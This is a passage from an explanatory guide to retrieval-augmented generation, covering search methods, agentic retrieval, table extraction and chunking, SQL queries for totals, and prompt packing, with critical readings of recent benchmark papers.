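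In corrective retrieval, a language model grades each retrieved text as relevant, ambiguous or irrelevant before the system uses it. If none is relevant, the system rewrites the question and searches again. The original version, CRAG, searches the web when the results look poor, which wouldn't help if the answer were in a private travel policy.

### Ten methods on financial reports

In April 2026, Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach (2026), in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG*, tested all these methods on T²-RAGBench, a collection of 23,088 questions about 7,318 financial documents that mix text and tables. The documents average 920 tokens, and the researchers indexed each one whole, so splitting had no effect on the results. They count ten methods and give main results for nine:

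| Method | Recall@5 | MRR@3 |
|---|---|---|
| HyDE | 0.544 | 0.318 |
| Dense retrieval | 0.587 | 0.351 |
| Dense retrieval with generated context | 0.615 | 0.373 |
| Multi-query retrieval | 0.640 | 0.397 |
| BM25 | 0.644 | 0.411 |
| Corrective retrieval | 0.658 | 0.415 |
| Hybrid retrieval | 0.695 | 0.433 |
| Hybrid retrieval with generated context | 0.717 | 0.454 |
| Hybrid retrieval with reranking | 0.816 | 0.605 |

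MRR@3 gives no credit for ranks below third.

Reranking the 50 best documents from hybrid retrieval helped far more than anything else, raising the share of questions with the right document in first place from 31 to 47 per cent. Akarsu and colleagues describe the cost as modest and put the time for all the questions at about an hour. At the rate they give, 300,000 tokens a minute, reading 50 full documents per question would take about 59 hours, so the one-hour estimate can be right only if the service read a small part of each document.

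HyDE did worse than searching with the plain question. Suppose someone asks for a company's net income in 2019, and the language model writes that it rose from 412 to 458 million dollars on strong sales in Asia. The model has made up the amounts and the reason. Thousands of passages in the collection describe some company's income in almost the same words, differing only in details such as the name, the year and the amounts. The invented details affect the embedding along with the real name and year, so they can make the search favour another company's report. The instruction to "include specific numbers and financial terms" probably made this worse.

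An invented passage works better when the model already knows roughly what the right document contains. In tests by Ferrazzi and colleagues, HyDE raised nDCG@10 from 0.662 to 0.811 on FEVER, a fact-checking test based on Wikipedia. It made almost no difference on Natural Questions, and it lowered the score by 0.018 on finance and 0.030 on grammar. When a reranker followed, HyDE instead raised those two scores by 0.020 and 0.010. The invented passage probably brought in some new candidates, and the reranker could remove the bad ones.

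In the ten-method comparison by Akarsu and colleagues, adding rewordings of the question raised dense retrieval's score from 0.587 to 0.640. They compare the 0.640 with BM25's 0.644 and call the benefit of multi-query retrieval negligible. This understates the benefit, because their multi-query version ran on dense retrieval, not BM25.

They likewise present corrective retrieval as an improvement on BM25, although it started with the top five results from hybrid retrieval and lowered their score from 0.695 to 0.658. The grader seems to have been too strict. It sent 63 per cent of questions back for another search, while hybrid retrieval had missed the right document for only about 31 per cent, so at least half of the retries must have started with the right document among the five.

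The comparison covers one field, and every answer is a number. A language model had also rewritten the questions to include details such as the company's name and the year of the report, which suits keyword search. The researchers used one main embedding model, and most of the failures they examined involved tables, so the ranking of methods could differ for ordinary prose.

One of the paper's figures can't be right as explained. The paper reports that the reranker's Recall@5 was 0.458 with only 20 candidates, because the right document was often missing from the list. But hybrid retrieval's Recall@20 was 0.877. The reranker would have had to rank nearly half of the right documents it received below the top five, even though it clearly improved the order of 50 candidates. The figure therefore doesn't show how many candidates a reranker needs.

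It is also unclear how much reranking improved the answers, because the researchers didn't measure answers for that method. GPT-4.1 mini gave the correct number 25.1 per cent of the time with BM25, 28.2 per cent with hybrid retrieval and 35.0 per cent when given the right document. T²-RAGBench had reported 72 to 79 per cent for that last condition, so the answer scores are harder to interpret than the search scores.

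### Questions that need two searches

Suppose the travel policy now covers thirty countries and has a separate chunk of hotel limits for each. The employee asks, "What can I spend per night on a hotel during this year's sales conference?" An announcement elsewhere in the company's files contains the sentence "The 2026 sales conference takes place in Bergen." The answer is 170 euros, from the chunk for Norway.

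A search with her question easily finds the announcement, because both mention the sales conference. But the question doesn't name a city, so nothing in it favours Norway over the other 29 countries. If the announcement takes one of the eight places in the prompt and hotel chunks chosen at random fill the other seven, the one for Norway gets in only 7 times out of 30, or 23 per cent. Reranking doesn't help, because the chunk for Norway doesn't mention the conference. Rewording the question can't add the city, because the model doesn't have that information, and HyDE would have to use an invented one.

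Two searches solve the problem:

```
Search 1:  2026 sales conference location
Found:     The 2026 sales conference takes place in Bergen.

Search 2:  hotel limit per night Bergen 2026
Found:     Bergen  | 165  | 170

Answer:    170 euros
```

Splitting a question into parts before searching is enough when the parts are independent, as in a question about the limits in both Oslo and Bergen. But here the second part lacks the name of the city until the first search returns it.

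*Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) compared a single search with a method that splits the question and searches repeatedly. Repeated searches substantially improved dense retrieval on most tests with multi-step questions, but not on MuSiQue. *Dissecting Agentic RAG* (2026) switched the parts of such a system on and off for 5,000 questions, using a model with 7 billion weights. Splitting the question improved accuracy but noticeably slowed the system, while reranking was worth keeping in every case. One component made the system worse by sending any search containing a name to BM25. Almost every step of these questions contains a name, so the system lost most of the benefit of dense retrieval.

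Each extra step takes time because the model has to read a longer prompt each time. *A2RAG* (2026) reports that IRCoT, which alternates between searching and reasoning, took an average of 4.8 seconds per multi-step question and more than 7.5 seconds for 5 per cent of questions. A method that limits the number of steps averaged 2.7 seconds.

### Agents that decide what to search for

In an agent, the language model itself controls these steps. The program gives the model tools, such as a search function. The model writes a request, the program runs it and adds the result to the prompt, and the model either makes another request or answers. Search tools often return only short extracts to save tokens. In *A-RAG* (2026), for instance, the keyword search returns chunk numbers and shortened sentences, and the model has to call a second tool to read a whole chunk.

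*AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Microsoft with four tools. One searches the whole collection with up to five wordings at once, another looks for words within a single document, and a third opens a document at a chosen line. The fourth summarises the work so far when the prompt gets too long and removes text the model no longer needs. After 15 rounds, the program makes the model answer with what it has.

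On long web pages from a test called BRIGHT, the agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked a correct page first for 49.6 per cent of questions, compared with 8.4 per cent for a single search using the same company search engine. That sixfold improvement overstates the benefit, because the search engine gives up some accuracy for speed and scale. The best embedding model, a fairer baseline, reached 27.8 per cent with one search. On 150 questions about long financial filings, the agent with GPT-5 mini answered 92 per cent correctly, compared with 94 per cent when the same model was given the right pages. The agent used 2.6 times as many tokens as a single search on BRIGHT and 7.8 times as many on the filings.

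Ferrazzi and colleagues found much less benefit. Their agent could only search or answer, and it used 3.3 times as many input tokens as a fixed pipeline and took 1.5 times as long. It was good at rewording questions, averaging an nDCG@10 of 0.556 over four collections, compared with 0.528 when the pipeline used HyDE for every question. But it searched again in only 10 per cent of cases, and when it did, an average of 53 per cent of the documents were the same as before. In the reranking test on finance and grammar, it averaged 0.439, while the pipeline with HyDE and a reranker averaged 0.495.

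The two results probably differ because the agents had different tools and tasks. Microsoft's agent could look inside long documents, which helps when the answer is one figure in a 140-page filing. Most questions in the other study had only one or two relevant documents, so there was less to gain from a second search. An agent can also use a reranker, as Ferrazzi and colleagues recommend. For the hotel limit in Oslo, a single search with reranking should be enough, but an agent is worth using for the conference question.

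### How agents go wrong

An agent may fail to search at all. In August 2026, *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested the built-in web search of four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It used 288 questions about facts that had changed since the models' training, such as who currently holds a position. The models searched on between 87.5 and 93.9 per cent of the questions, and every answer given without a search was wrong. GPT-5 mini skipped the search most often, and these skipped searches account for about two fifths of its errors.

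Overall accuracy was between 61 and 71 per cent. When a model searched but still answered wrongly, the usual cause was a badly worded search or an outdated or weak source. The model had the right information but failed to use it in only 7 to 16 per cent of these cases. A second search rarely made up for a failed first one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 76 per cent of questions when it searched once and on 27 per cent when it searched twice. Models tend to search again when a question is difficult, so the second search didn't necessarily cause the lower accuracy.

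A simple program that always searched Google and gave the model a summary of the top two results did much better, getting 85 to 91 per cent correct. It used a different search engine, so the gap isn't only due to the models' decisions. But a program that always searches can't skip a necessary search, and skipping one saved little because the built-in search cost about one cent per question. Newer models may search more reliably than these four. If a travel policy changes every year, a designer can make the first search compulsory so that the model can't skip it.

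Ferrazzi and colleagues found a larger failure of this kind. Their agent searched for only 49 per cent of the claims in FEVER that required a search, probably because it treated many claims as general knowledge and judged them without checking. They suggest that it searched too often, but that would instead lower the share of its searches that were necessary, which works out at about 94 per cent.

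In a longer sequence of searches, an early mistake affects everything after it. Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, sort failed attempts into four types, which the conference question can illustrate:

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Format | The agent finds the right limit but writes it in a form that the test doesn't accept. |
| Reasoning | The agent has the Bergen row and takes the 2025 amount. |
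| Retriever | The agent searches for the Bergen limit, but the search doesn't return it. |
| Search | The agent takes Oslo from last year's announcement and searches for the Oslo limit. |

The last error is especially hard for the employee to notice, because the agent can show her a real passage that states the Oslo limit. It is also the hardest to repair. Jiao and colleagues built a program that finds the first wrong step and redoes the work from there. It fixed 40 per cent of format errors but only 17 per cent of retriever errors and 13 per cent of search errors. Starting again from the beginning fixed only 7 to 17 per cent of all failures, depending on the agent, because the agent often repeated its mistake. The experiments used small models with about 8 billion weights and covered only answers already known to be wrong. A company's system has no way to identify those answers in advance.

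Training an agent to search doesn't reliably prevent these errors. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, compared four ways of training agents by rewarding correct answers. After training with three of the four, the agents' individual searches found a smaller share of the needed documents than the untrained model's searches did. Allowing more searches than in training never raised accuracy by more than 0.3 points.

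Adding missing documents to the index raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the training methods. The standard copy of Wikipedia for such experiments lacked 295,331 of the documents that the test collections rely on, so 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions had missing evidence. One agent still answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once, presumably from memory, and the training rewarded it as if its searches had worked.

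### Plain text search instead of an index

An agent can search a company's documents with grep, a program that prints every line containing a given word or pattern. It might list the lines that contain "Oslo", keep those that also contain "accommodation", and read the text around each match. If there are no matches, it can try "hotel" instead. This requires no embeddings, and because the agent searches the current files, there is no index to keep up to date.

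Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, argue that a ranked list of chunks limits a capable agent, because later reasoning can't recover evidence that the search left out. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 either command-line tools or a search tool based on embeddings, and tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions with about 100,000 documents. With command-line tools, accuracy was 80 per cent and the total cost was $1,016, compared with 69 per cent and $1,440 with embeddings.

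Li and colleagues conclude that command-line tools help mainly by letting the agent examine a document closely and use its details in the next search. Most of the gain didn't come from finding more documents. Of the 176 questions that only the agent with these tools answered correctly, the agent with embeddings had found at least one of the right documents for 142, and all of them for 59. A weaker model, GPT-5.4 nano, also did better on 100 of the questions with only grep and a tool for reading files, scoring 61 per cent compared with 45 per cent with embeddings.

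The advantage depends on the size of the collection. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents by adding unrelated web pages, accuracy fell by 13.6 points and tool calls per question rose from 39 to 87. With 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5 per cent. A common word such as "hotel" matches too many lines in a large collection, and grep doesn't rank them. A company with half a million files would have a larger collection than any in this test.

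The agent in *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) searches PDF files for words and patterns without a vector index. Suresh and colleagues list a score of 32.7 per cent for this approach on the financial filings, above the 24.2 per cent for traditional RAG but far below the 92 per cent for their own agent. The systems may have used different language models, so their tools may not explain the whole gap.

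*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with embeddings on 116 questions about long chat histories, using ten combinations of a language model and a harness, the program that runs the model and passes it tool results. When the harness put the search results straight into the prompt, grep was more accurate in all ten combinations. When it saved them to a file that the model had to open, embeddings were more accurate in five. The change was largest for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, where accuracy with grep fell from 93 to 55 per cent.

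Even the first result is less clear than it looks. One of the harnesses, Chronos, began every question with 15 results from the embedding search, so its supposedly grep-only agents had help from embeddings. In a second experiment with the full chat histories, embeddings did better in five of nine combinations. Sen and colleagues also point out that the answers were often exact dates, counts or preferences, which suit a search for literal text.

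*A New Role for Relevance* (2026) combines the two methods. The agent first runs an embedding search with the original question to get a list of documents ranked by relevance, then uses grep on only those documents. A fast version of grep normally searches many files at once and prints matches in whatever order it finds them, so the program makes it search the listed files one at a time, in order. For the employee's question, the embedding search would only have to place the travel policy near the top of the list, and a grep search for "Oslo" could then find the row with 195.

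## Why tables are hard to retrieve and read

A table cell means something only together with its headings. In the travel policy, 195 is the hotel limit for Oslo in 2026 because it is in the "Oslo" row and the "2026" column. A line above the table gives the currency, euros. A reader sees all this at a glance, but a search program and a language model usually receive the table as one long string of characters, in which "2026" can be far from the 195 it belongs to.

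Suppose the table lists sixty cities and the splitter cuts it just below the header row. The next chunk then begins like this:

```
Oslo    | 180  | 195
Bergen  | 165  | 170
```

This chunk doesn't show which year each amount belongs to, or that the amounts are hotel limits. A keyword search for "hotel", "Oslo" and "2026" can match it only on "Oslo". If the chunk reaches the prompt anyway and the table listed the newest year first, the model will probably pick the wrong amount.

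### What extraction does to rows and columns

A PDF mostly records where characters appear on the page, so the parser has to work out a table's columns from the gaps between characters. If a gap is narrow, the parser may merge two columns, so that "180 195" becomes a single cell under "2025" and the 2026 column stays empty. If a long city name runs over two lines, the parser may split one row into two.

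*Empirical Evaluation of PDF Parsing and Chunking for Financial Question Answering* (El Bachyr, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared six free parsers on 116 questions about tables in company reports. With the same search method, the mean reciprocal rank went from 0.758 with PyPDF2, which can't detect tables, to 0.807 with pdfplumber, which can. The slowest parser, Unstructured, took 18 times as long per page as pdfplumber and came third. The gap between best and worst may be modest because a search counted as successful if it found the right page, and a page with scrambled columns still contains all its words. Scrambled columns would probably do more harm when a model has to read one cell from the page.

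*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores parsers by how much harm their errors could do. Under its rules, an error that could mislead a reader, such as two swapped column headings, should lower an otherwise correct page's score by at least 10 points out of 100, however long the page is. On tables, the best parser, LlamaParse, scored 94.6, while parsers from other companies in the overall top ten scored between 81.4 and 90.3. LlamaIndex makes both the test and LlamaParse, so LlamaParse's lead needs independent confirmation, but the spread among the others suggests that the choice of parser matters.

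The text around a table can also disappear. The program in *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (2026) reads PDFs with another package, which can't extract captions or footnotes. In the travel policy, this could remove "Amounts in euros" and the sentence about trade fairs. In one of the paper's examples, joined cells in the first header row caused extraction to fail on a PDF made from a Word document. Word files and spreadsheets record their rows and columns explicitly, so a company that still has the original file should index it instead of the PDF.

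### Splits that separate a row from its headings

One fix for the header problem is to write the column name before every value, so the Oslo row becomes "City: Oslo, 2025: 180, 2026: 195". This works only if the splitter also keeps each row whole.

Guttal, Magotra and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Chunking for Tabular Data in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the two measures separately on a large table about merger contracts. Each row holds a contract's name, a clause, a legal question about the clause, and the answer. For the first index, they split the plain text recursively. For the second, they added the column names to the text before splitting it the same way. For the third, they also added the column names but cut only between rows, or between fields if a row was too long for a chunk.

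| Version | Chunks | Recall@1, keyword search | Recall@1, hybrid search with reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, recursive splitting | 61,923 | 36.6% | 34.7% |
| Column names, recursive splitting | 87,854 | 32.6% | 32.0% |
| Column names, cuts between rows | 42,593 | 75.4% | 53.9% |

Adding column names alone made the search slightly worse. The names lengthened the text, so the ordinary splitter made more cuts, and more of them fell inside a row.

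The jump to 75.4 per cent overstates the improvement a user would notice. Guttal and colleagues built each query from a contract's name and a legal question, and counted a chunk as correct if it contained the name and the question's label. A method that keeps rows whole keeps those two fields together by design. The queries also used exact strings from the table, which suits keyword search and may be why keyword search beat hybrid search. The test still shows how often ordinary splitting divides a row between chunks.

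### One embedding for many rows

Even a chunk with intact rows and headings can be hard to find by its embedding. If a chunk has one row about Oslo and 29 about other cities, its embedding has to represent all 30 rows.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, measured this effect inside single tables. They wrote each row as a sentence that included the column names, then searched for the row that answers a question. With Qwen3-4B, an embedding model, Recall@1 was 0.871 when every row had its own embedding and 0.387 when ten rows shared one. With Stella, another embedding model, it was 0.852 and 0.497. Recall was higher with separate embeddings even though the search had about ten times as many to choose from.

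Shuffling the columns within a row made little difference, but cutting each row down to the fields needed to identify it lowered Recall@1 for single rows to 0.619 with both models. The other fields apparently help an embedding model recognise what a row is about, so a designer shouldn't strip them out to save space.

Embeddings also only weakly capture which values belong in the same row. In another experiment, Tian and colleagues shuffled the values within each column, so a row might combine one city's name with another city's limit. With Qwen3-4B and one mix of table formats, the search still ranked the right table first for 31.4 per cent of questions, down from 37.1 per cent.

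Row order also affects retrieval. Given two tables with the same rows in a different order, Qwen3-4B usually gave the higher rank to the one with the relevant row directly below the header. An alphabetical table of cities would therefore be easier to retrieve for a question about Aarhus than for one about Oslo.

Akarsu and colleagues looked for the causes of failure in their comparison of ten search methods on financial documents. Hybrid retrieval had left the right document out of its top five for 7,188 questions. They took a sample of 100 and had GPT-5.4 sort them:

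| Cause assigned by GPT-5.4 | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| Table structure mismatch | 73% |
| Numerical reasoning | 20% |
| Different vocabulary | 5% |
| Ambiguous question | 1% |
| Long document | 1% |

"Table structure mismatch" means that the answer is in a table whose text doesn't embed well. For a question about net income in 2019, for example, "net income" and "2019" may be in separate cells. "Numerical reasoning" covers questions that need a calculation, such as the change from one year to the next. The index held whole documents, so splitting did not cause these failures.

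The 73 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. A language model assigned the labels, and the paper mentions no human check of them. Nor did anyone label a sample of successful searches. If most of those answers were in tables too, the figure reflects how common tables are in the collection more than why searches failed. The proposed explanation also applies only to dense retrieval, which is half of the hybrid search. BM25 scores a document the same whether or not "net income" and "2019" are next to each other, yet in 71 per cent of all the failures, both methods had missed the right document. Some of these failures may have involved reports that share nearly all their wording with the right one, a cause that none of the five categories covers.

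### Tables that look alike

Companies often keep a series of tables with the same columns, such as one list of expenses per quarter. All of them may match the topic of a question even though only one contains the answer. Answerability is whether a text contains enough information to answer the question.

Tian and colleagues built TCR-Bench to measure how well a search recognises the table that can answer a question. The tables come from Spider and BIRD, two collections for testing programs that turn questions into database queries. For each question, they kept one table that contains the answer and made several look-alikes from the same source. Some lack a column that the question needs. Others lack between 30 and 70 per cent of the original rows, including the ones with the answer, or contain a new selection of rows. A program then checked that no other table in the collection could answer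 the question. The test has 209 questions and 637 tables, each about 7,000 tokens long.

One of the paper's illustrations shows how the wrong table can score higher than the right one. The question asks which supplier had deliveries more than two weeks overdue in the third quarter of 2023. The table with the answer gets a similarity score of 0.88, but a table for other periods gets 0.89 because it contains a delay of 14 days, which is close in meaning to "two weeks".

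These are the results for Qwen3-8B, which shared the top score for finding the answerable table among the seven embedding models in the main comparison:

| | Embeddings alone | After reranking the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| A table from the right group ranked first | 67.0% | 76.6% |
| The answerable table ranked first | 18.2% | 57.4% |
| The answerable table in the top five | 66.5% | 65.6% |

The embedding search found the right topic but was little better than chance at picking the table that could answer the question. Once it had reached the right group, it chose that table about 27 per cent of the time. A random choice within the group would succeed 22 per cent of the time, or 30 per cent if the look-alikes that lack a column were excluded.

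Tian and colleagues also measured how the tables given to a model affect its answers. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it contains. A Qwen3 language model with 30 billion weights scored 0.755 when given only the right table, 0.330 with the five highest-ranked tables, and 0.014 with no table.

Missed tables explain only part of that fall. The right table was among the five for 66.5 per cent of questions, so a model that used it equally well each time would have scored about 0.50. The remaining drop to 0.33 must come mostly from how the model used the tables it received. It may have taken values from the look-alikes, or the extra 28,000 or so tokens may have made it less accurate, as in the long-prompt experiments by Du, Tian and colleagues.

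Unlike an embedding model, the reranker can check whether a table has a row for the third quarter of 2023 with a delay of more than two weeks. The reranker is the same size as the embedding model that produced the 57.4 per cent, and both started from the same trained model, so the gain probably comes from processing the question and the table together. But reranking ten tables of 7,000 tokens each means processing about 70,000 tokens for every question.

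Reranking didn't raise the share of questions with the right table in the top five, so a system that still passes five tables to the model gains only a better order. It would do better to pass fewer, because after reranking the top two contained the right table for 63.2 per cent of questions, almost as often as the top five, with three fewer tables to confuse the model.

Training the embedding model on answerability was less useful. A small Qwen3 model's score rose from 18.2 to 49.3 per cent on the questions it had trained on. But on a separate collection of company tables, it ranked the right table first for 6.5 per cent of questions, slightly fewer than before. Its score on TabFact, an ordinary test of table search, fell from 41.4 to 18.4 per cent.

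### Do real collections contain such look-alikes?

TCR-Bench is deliberately harder than most collections. On two ordinary tests without groups of look-alike tables, Qwen3-4B ranked the right table first for about half of the questions, compared with 17.2 per cent on TCR-Bench.

Tian and colleagues also disguised the contents to prevent simple word matching. They reworded the column names, wrote some dates with Roman numerals and spelled out some numbers as words. BM25 ranked the right table first for only one of the 209 questions, but this is weak evidence of how keyword search would perform on a company's ordinary files, where years are usually written in digits. The questions also identify a table only by the values in its rows, whereas a real table often has a title or file name that gives the period it covers.

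To test whether the problem also occurs in tables they had not constructed, the researchers assembled Real-TCR from 217 tables in a partner company's operating records. The company had already divided its data by period, department and the like, and nobody altered the tables to make them confusing. Company staff wrote the 77 questions. The best embedding model, from Jina, ranked a table from the right group first for 94.8 per cent of questions, but ranked the right table first for only 14.3 per cent. A random choice within a group would be correct 4.7 per cent of the time.

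The natural tables therefore show the same pattern as the artificial ones, with an even wider gap between finding the group and finding the table. The evidence is thin, since 14.3 per cent is only 11 questions and the contract with the partner company prevents other researchers from repeating the test. It also comes from a collection with large groups of similar tables. A company with one hotel table per year has a smaller problem, and labelling each table with its period of validity can solve it when the question gives a date. Labels help less with a question such as "Which order arrived 18 days late?", where only the contents distinguish the tables.

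### Merged cells

A model can have the right table in its prompt and still read the wrong cell, particularly if one heading covers several columns. Suppose the company replaces the sentence about trade fairs with extra columns:

```
        |        2025        |        2026
City    | Standard | Fair    | Standard | Fair
Oslo    | 180      | 198     | 195      | 214.50
```

On the page, "2026" covers the last two columns. If the extracted text keeps the years but not how many columns each one covers, the first line becomes "City | 2025 | 2026", above a row with four amounts. Anyone matching years to amounts from the left would then pair 2026 with 198, which is the trade-fair limit for 2025.

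*CLEAR* (2026) compared how well two programs extracted 30 tables, 24 of which had merged cells or headers of two or more rows. Qwen3.5-4B, a small general-purpose model, repeatedly merged or split cells wrongly, while the dedicated parser MinerU got only one table wrong. Even a correctly extracted table can be hard for a model to read. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) found that most models struggled with merged cells, and that nearly all failed when given a large table as shuffled chunks, even though each chunk repeated the headings.

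The simplest repair is to remove the merged cells before indexing. A program can copy each wide heading into every column below it, which gives "2025 standard", "2025 fair", "2026 standard" and "2026 fair". It can also copy a tall cell into every row it covers, so that "Norway" appears beside both Oslo and Bergen. But the program can't do this if the parser has lost the information about how far each merged cell extends.

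### Choosing how to store a table

A small table is usually best kept whole, with its title and notes. In *Advancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Structured Enterprise and Internal Data*, Cheerla (2025) found that whole-table chunks were effective for tables with fewer than ten rows in personnel policies. For larger tables, indexing each row separately made row-specific searches much more precise. Cheerla's figures cover a complete system with several other improvements, so they don't show how much the table handling contributed.

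A row that stands alone has to carry everything that the table gave it. For the Oslo row, the chunk might be:

```
Travel policy 2026, hotel limits per night, in euros.
City: Oslo. Limit in 2025: 180. Limit in 2026: 195.
```

However, a table of sixty cities would need sixty copies of the title and column names. The chunk also lacks the sentence about trade fairs. Treating the row as a child chunk and the whole table as its parent solves this problem, as it does for prose. In TCR-Bench, ranking each table by its best-matching row with Qwen3-8B put the right table first for 28.2 per cent of questions, up from 18.2 per cent, but still well below the result with reranking.

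Row chunks work best when each row describes one thing. If a table has years down the side and sixty cities across the top, each row contains every city's limit for one year, and its embedding again has to represent all sixty. When Tian and colleagues swapped rows and columns, the share for Qwen3-4B fell from 17.2 to 8.1 per cent with one embedding per table, and from 24.9 to 20.1 per cent with one per row. A program can swap the rows and columns of such tables before indexing them.

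The format a table is written in may also matter. In a smaller test of six formats, including HTML, Markdown and plain sentences, Qwen3-4B found between 18.6 and 25.7 per cent of the right tables, while Stella ranged from 8.6 per cent with HTML to 31.4 per cent with sentences. Tian and colleagues call the search broadly stable across formats, which is fair for Qwen3-4B but less so for Stella, so a company should try a few formats with its own embedding model.

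A language model can also write a description of each table, which is used for the search, and the whole table is then returned to the model that answers. A description such as "nightly hotel limits for employees, by city, 2025 and 2026" resembles a question more closely than a block of numbers does. In TCR-Bench, adding generated descriptions to the tables raised the share of questions for which Qwen3-8B ranked the right group first from 67.0 to 74.2 per cent, but lowered the share for which it ranked the right table first from 18.2 to 15.3 per cent. Similar tables get similar descriptions, so this method suits a collection of tables on different subjects. The test embedded each description together with the table's contents, and a description indexed alone might perform differently.

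Models that accept images can read a page with its merged cells and column widths intact. The best general-purpose model in ParseBench-2, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 94.1 on tables, close to LlamaParse's score, and the leading general-purpose models had a higher median table score than the dedicated parsers. The result in *CLEAR* was probably worse because the model was much smaller. Opus 5.5 cost 6.5 cents per page, or $2.60 for a forty-page policy, compared with 2.8 cents per page for LlamaParse. Doulcet and colleagues tested how accurately the models copied out a page, not how well they answered questions about it. Keyword search still needs text, so a system might search the extracted text and then add an image of the page to the prompt.

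### Why totals and averages need a database query

All these methods help the system find a particular row or table, but some questions depend on hundreds of rows. Suppose the company also keeps a spreadsheet with one row for every hotel stay, and a manager asks how much the company spent on hotels in Oslo in 2026. If 400 rows match, at an average of 180 euros, the answer is 72,000 euros. A search that returns only the eight best-matching rows gives the model stays worth about 1,440 euros.

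A larger k doesn't solve the problem. A correct total includes every matching row and no others, but a search ranks rows by similarity without showing where the matches end. Even if the search had a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each of the 400 rows, it would find all of them only 67 per cent of the time, assuming independent misses. An average of the top eight is also unreliable, because they are the rows most similar to the question, not a random sample. The search can miss the maximum too, since the most expensive stay may well be among the other 392 rows.

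Putting the complete table into the prompt removes the search problem, but the model still has to select the rows and do the arithmetic. In TCR-Bench, with only the correct table in the prompt, F1 was 0.884 for questions about a single value and 0.711 for questions that involve filtering rows by a condition. It was 0.571 for questions that involve a sum, average, minimum or maximum, and 0.179 for the same type of question when the prompt contained five retrieved tables. A stronger model would probably calculate more accurately, but it would still need every row in the prompt.

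A database avoids both problems. The language model receives the question and a description of the columns, and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases:

```
SELECT SUM(amount_eur)
FROM   hotel_stays
WHERE  city = 'Oslo'
  AND  check_in >= '2026-01-01'
  AND  check_in <  '2027-01-01';
```

The database checks every row against the conditions and adds up the amounts exactly, whether the table has 400 rows or 4 million, so the model only has to report the result.

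Databases can also remove some of the confusion between similar tables. If the company loads all its quarterly lists into one table with a date column, the query can filter by quarter, and retrieval no longer depends on distinguishing nearly identical embeddings. But if it loads each list as a separate table, the model has to choose the right one by name.

A query is less suitable for the hotel limits. It could return 195 for Oslo in 2026, but the sentence about trade fairs isn't in any row, so an employee travelling to a fair would get the wrong limit. A database works well for long lists of uniform records, but a table surrounded by explanations is better kept with its text.

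### How generated queries go wrong

A badly formed query usually produces an error message, which the model can use to correct the query. A query that runs but answers a slightly different question is more dangerous, because its result looks as exact as a correct one.

Spelling is a common cause. If 60 of the 400 rows have "Oslo, Norway" in the city column, the condition `city = 'Oslo'` skips them, and the total is too low. Showing the model the column's values before it writes the query reduces this risk. But it doesn't clarify what the manager meant by "spent in 2026". The query above counts a stay from 30 December to 2 January entirely in the year it began, and includes cancelled bookings if their amounts are still in the table.

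Combining tables can make a query count the same money twice. To break the total down by department, the query has to match each stay with a list of employees. If an employee who changed departments is listed twice, each of her stays appears twice in the result, and a 500-euro stay adds 1,000 euros to the total.

Other errors begin when someone loads the data. If the amounts are stored as text, the database compares them character by character and puts "95" above "180", so a query for the most expensive stay can return a cheap one. Blank cells can also distort averages. For two stays at 195 and 185 euros and a third with no recorded amount, SQL ignores the blank and returns 190, but if the import program has replaced the blank with a zero, it returns 126.67. A parser that merges two columns causes errors here as it does in a search index, but the wrong figure is harder to notice once it is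 added into a total.

The system should therefore show the query and the number of rows used along with the answer. Few managers will read the SQL, but many can tell whether the row count is plausible. If the answer is based on 340 stays and the travel desk knows it booked about 400 in Oslo, one of the query's conditions is probably too narrow.

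## How the model uses, misuses or ignores retrieved text

The employee can get a wrong answer even if the chunk with the hotel limits is among the eight the system selects. The program that builds the prompt may cut off the Oslo row. Even if the prompt includes the whole table, the model may answer from a neighbouring passage, repeat an older figure or cite a page that contradicts its answer.

### Packing the prompt

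The program usually has a fixed number of tokens for retrieved text and adds chunks in order of rank until the next one doesn't fit. It should leave that chunk out entirely rather than shorten it. Shortening can remove the lower rows of a table or a sentence the model needs, and the model may have no sign that anything is missing.

Raising the limit on retrieved text often adds little evidence. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cut the source texts of three question collections to at most 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens. Raising the limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of questions that could be answered from the text. Raising it to 10,000 made almost no difference, perhaps because some of the sources were shorter than that. The experiments with blank filler also showed that long prompts can lower accuracy by themselves.

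The program should also copy each document's title and period of validity into the prompt, because a search filter can use these labels without passing them to the model. If two versions of the travel policy get through the filter without these labels, the model receives two tables with different amounts and has no basis for choosing between them.

### Passages that are close but wrong

Suppose the eight chunks include a newsletter with the sentence "In 2026 a hotel in Oslo costs about 240 euros per night." That sentence resembles the employee's question more closely than the table does, but it gives a market price, and she asked what she may spend.

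In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such errors inside Llama-3 8B, a small open model. A language model processes its prompt in a stack of layers, each of which updates the numbers that represent every token. For each answer, the researchers estimated how strongly tokens influenced one another from layer to layer and drew the result as a network called an attribution graph. They compared 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from each of three collections of multi-step questions. The graphs of correct answers had longer chains of influence and more connections than those of wrong answers, which were dominated by a few tokens.

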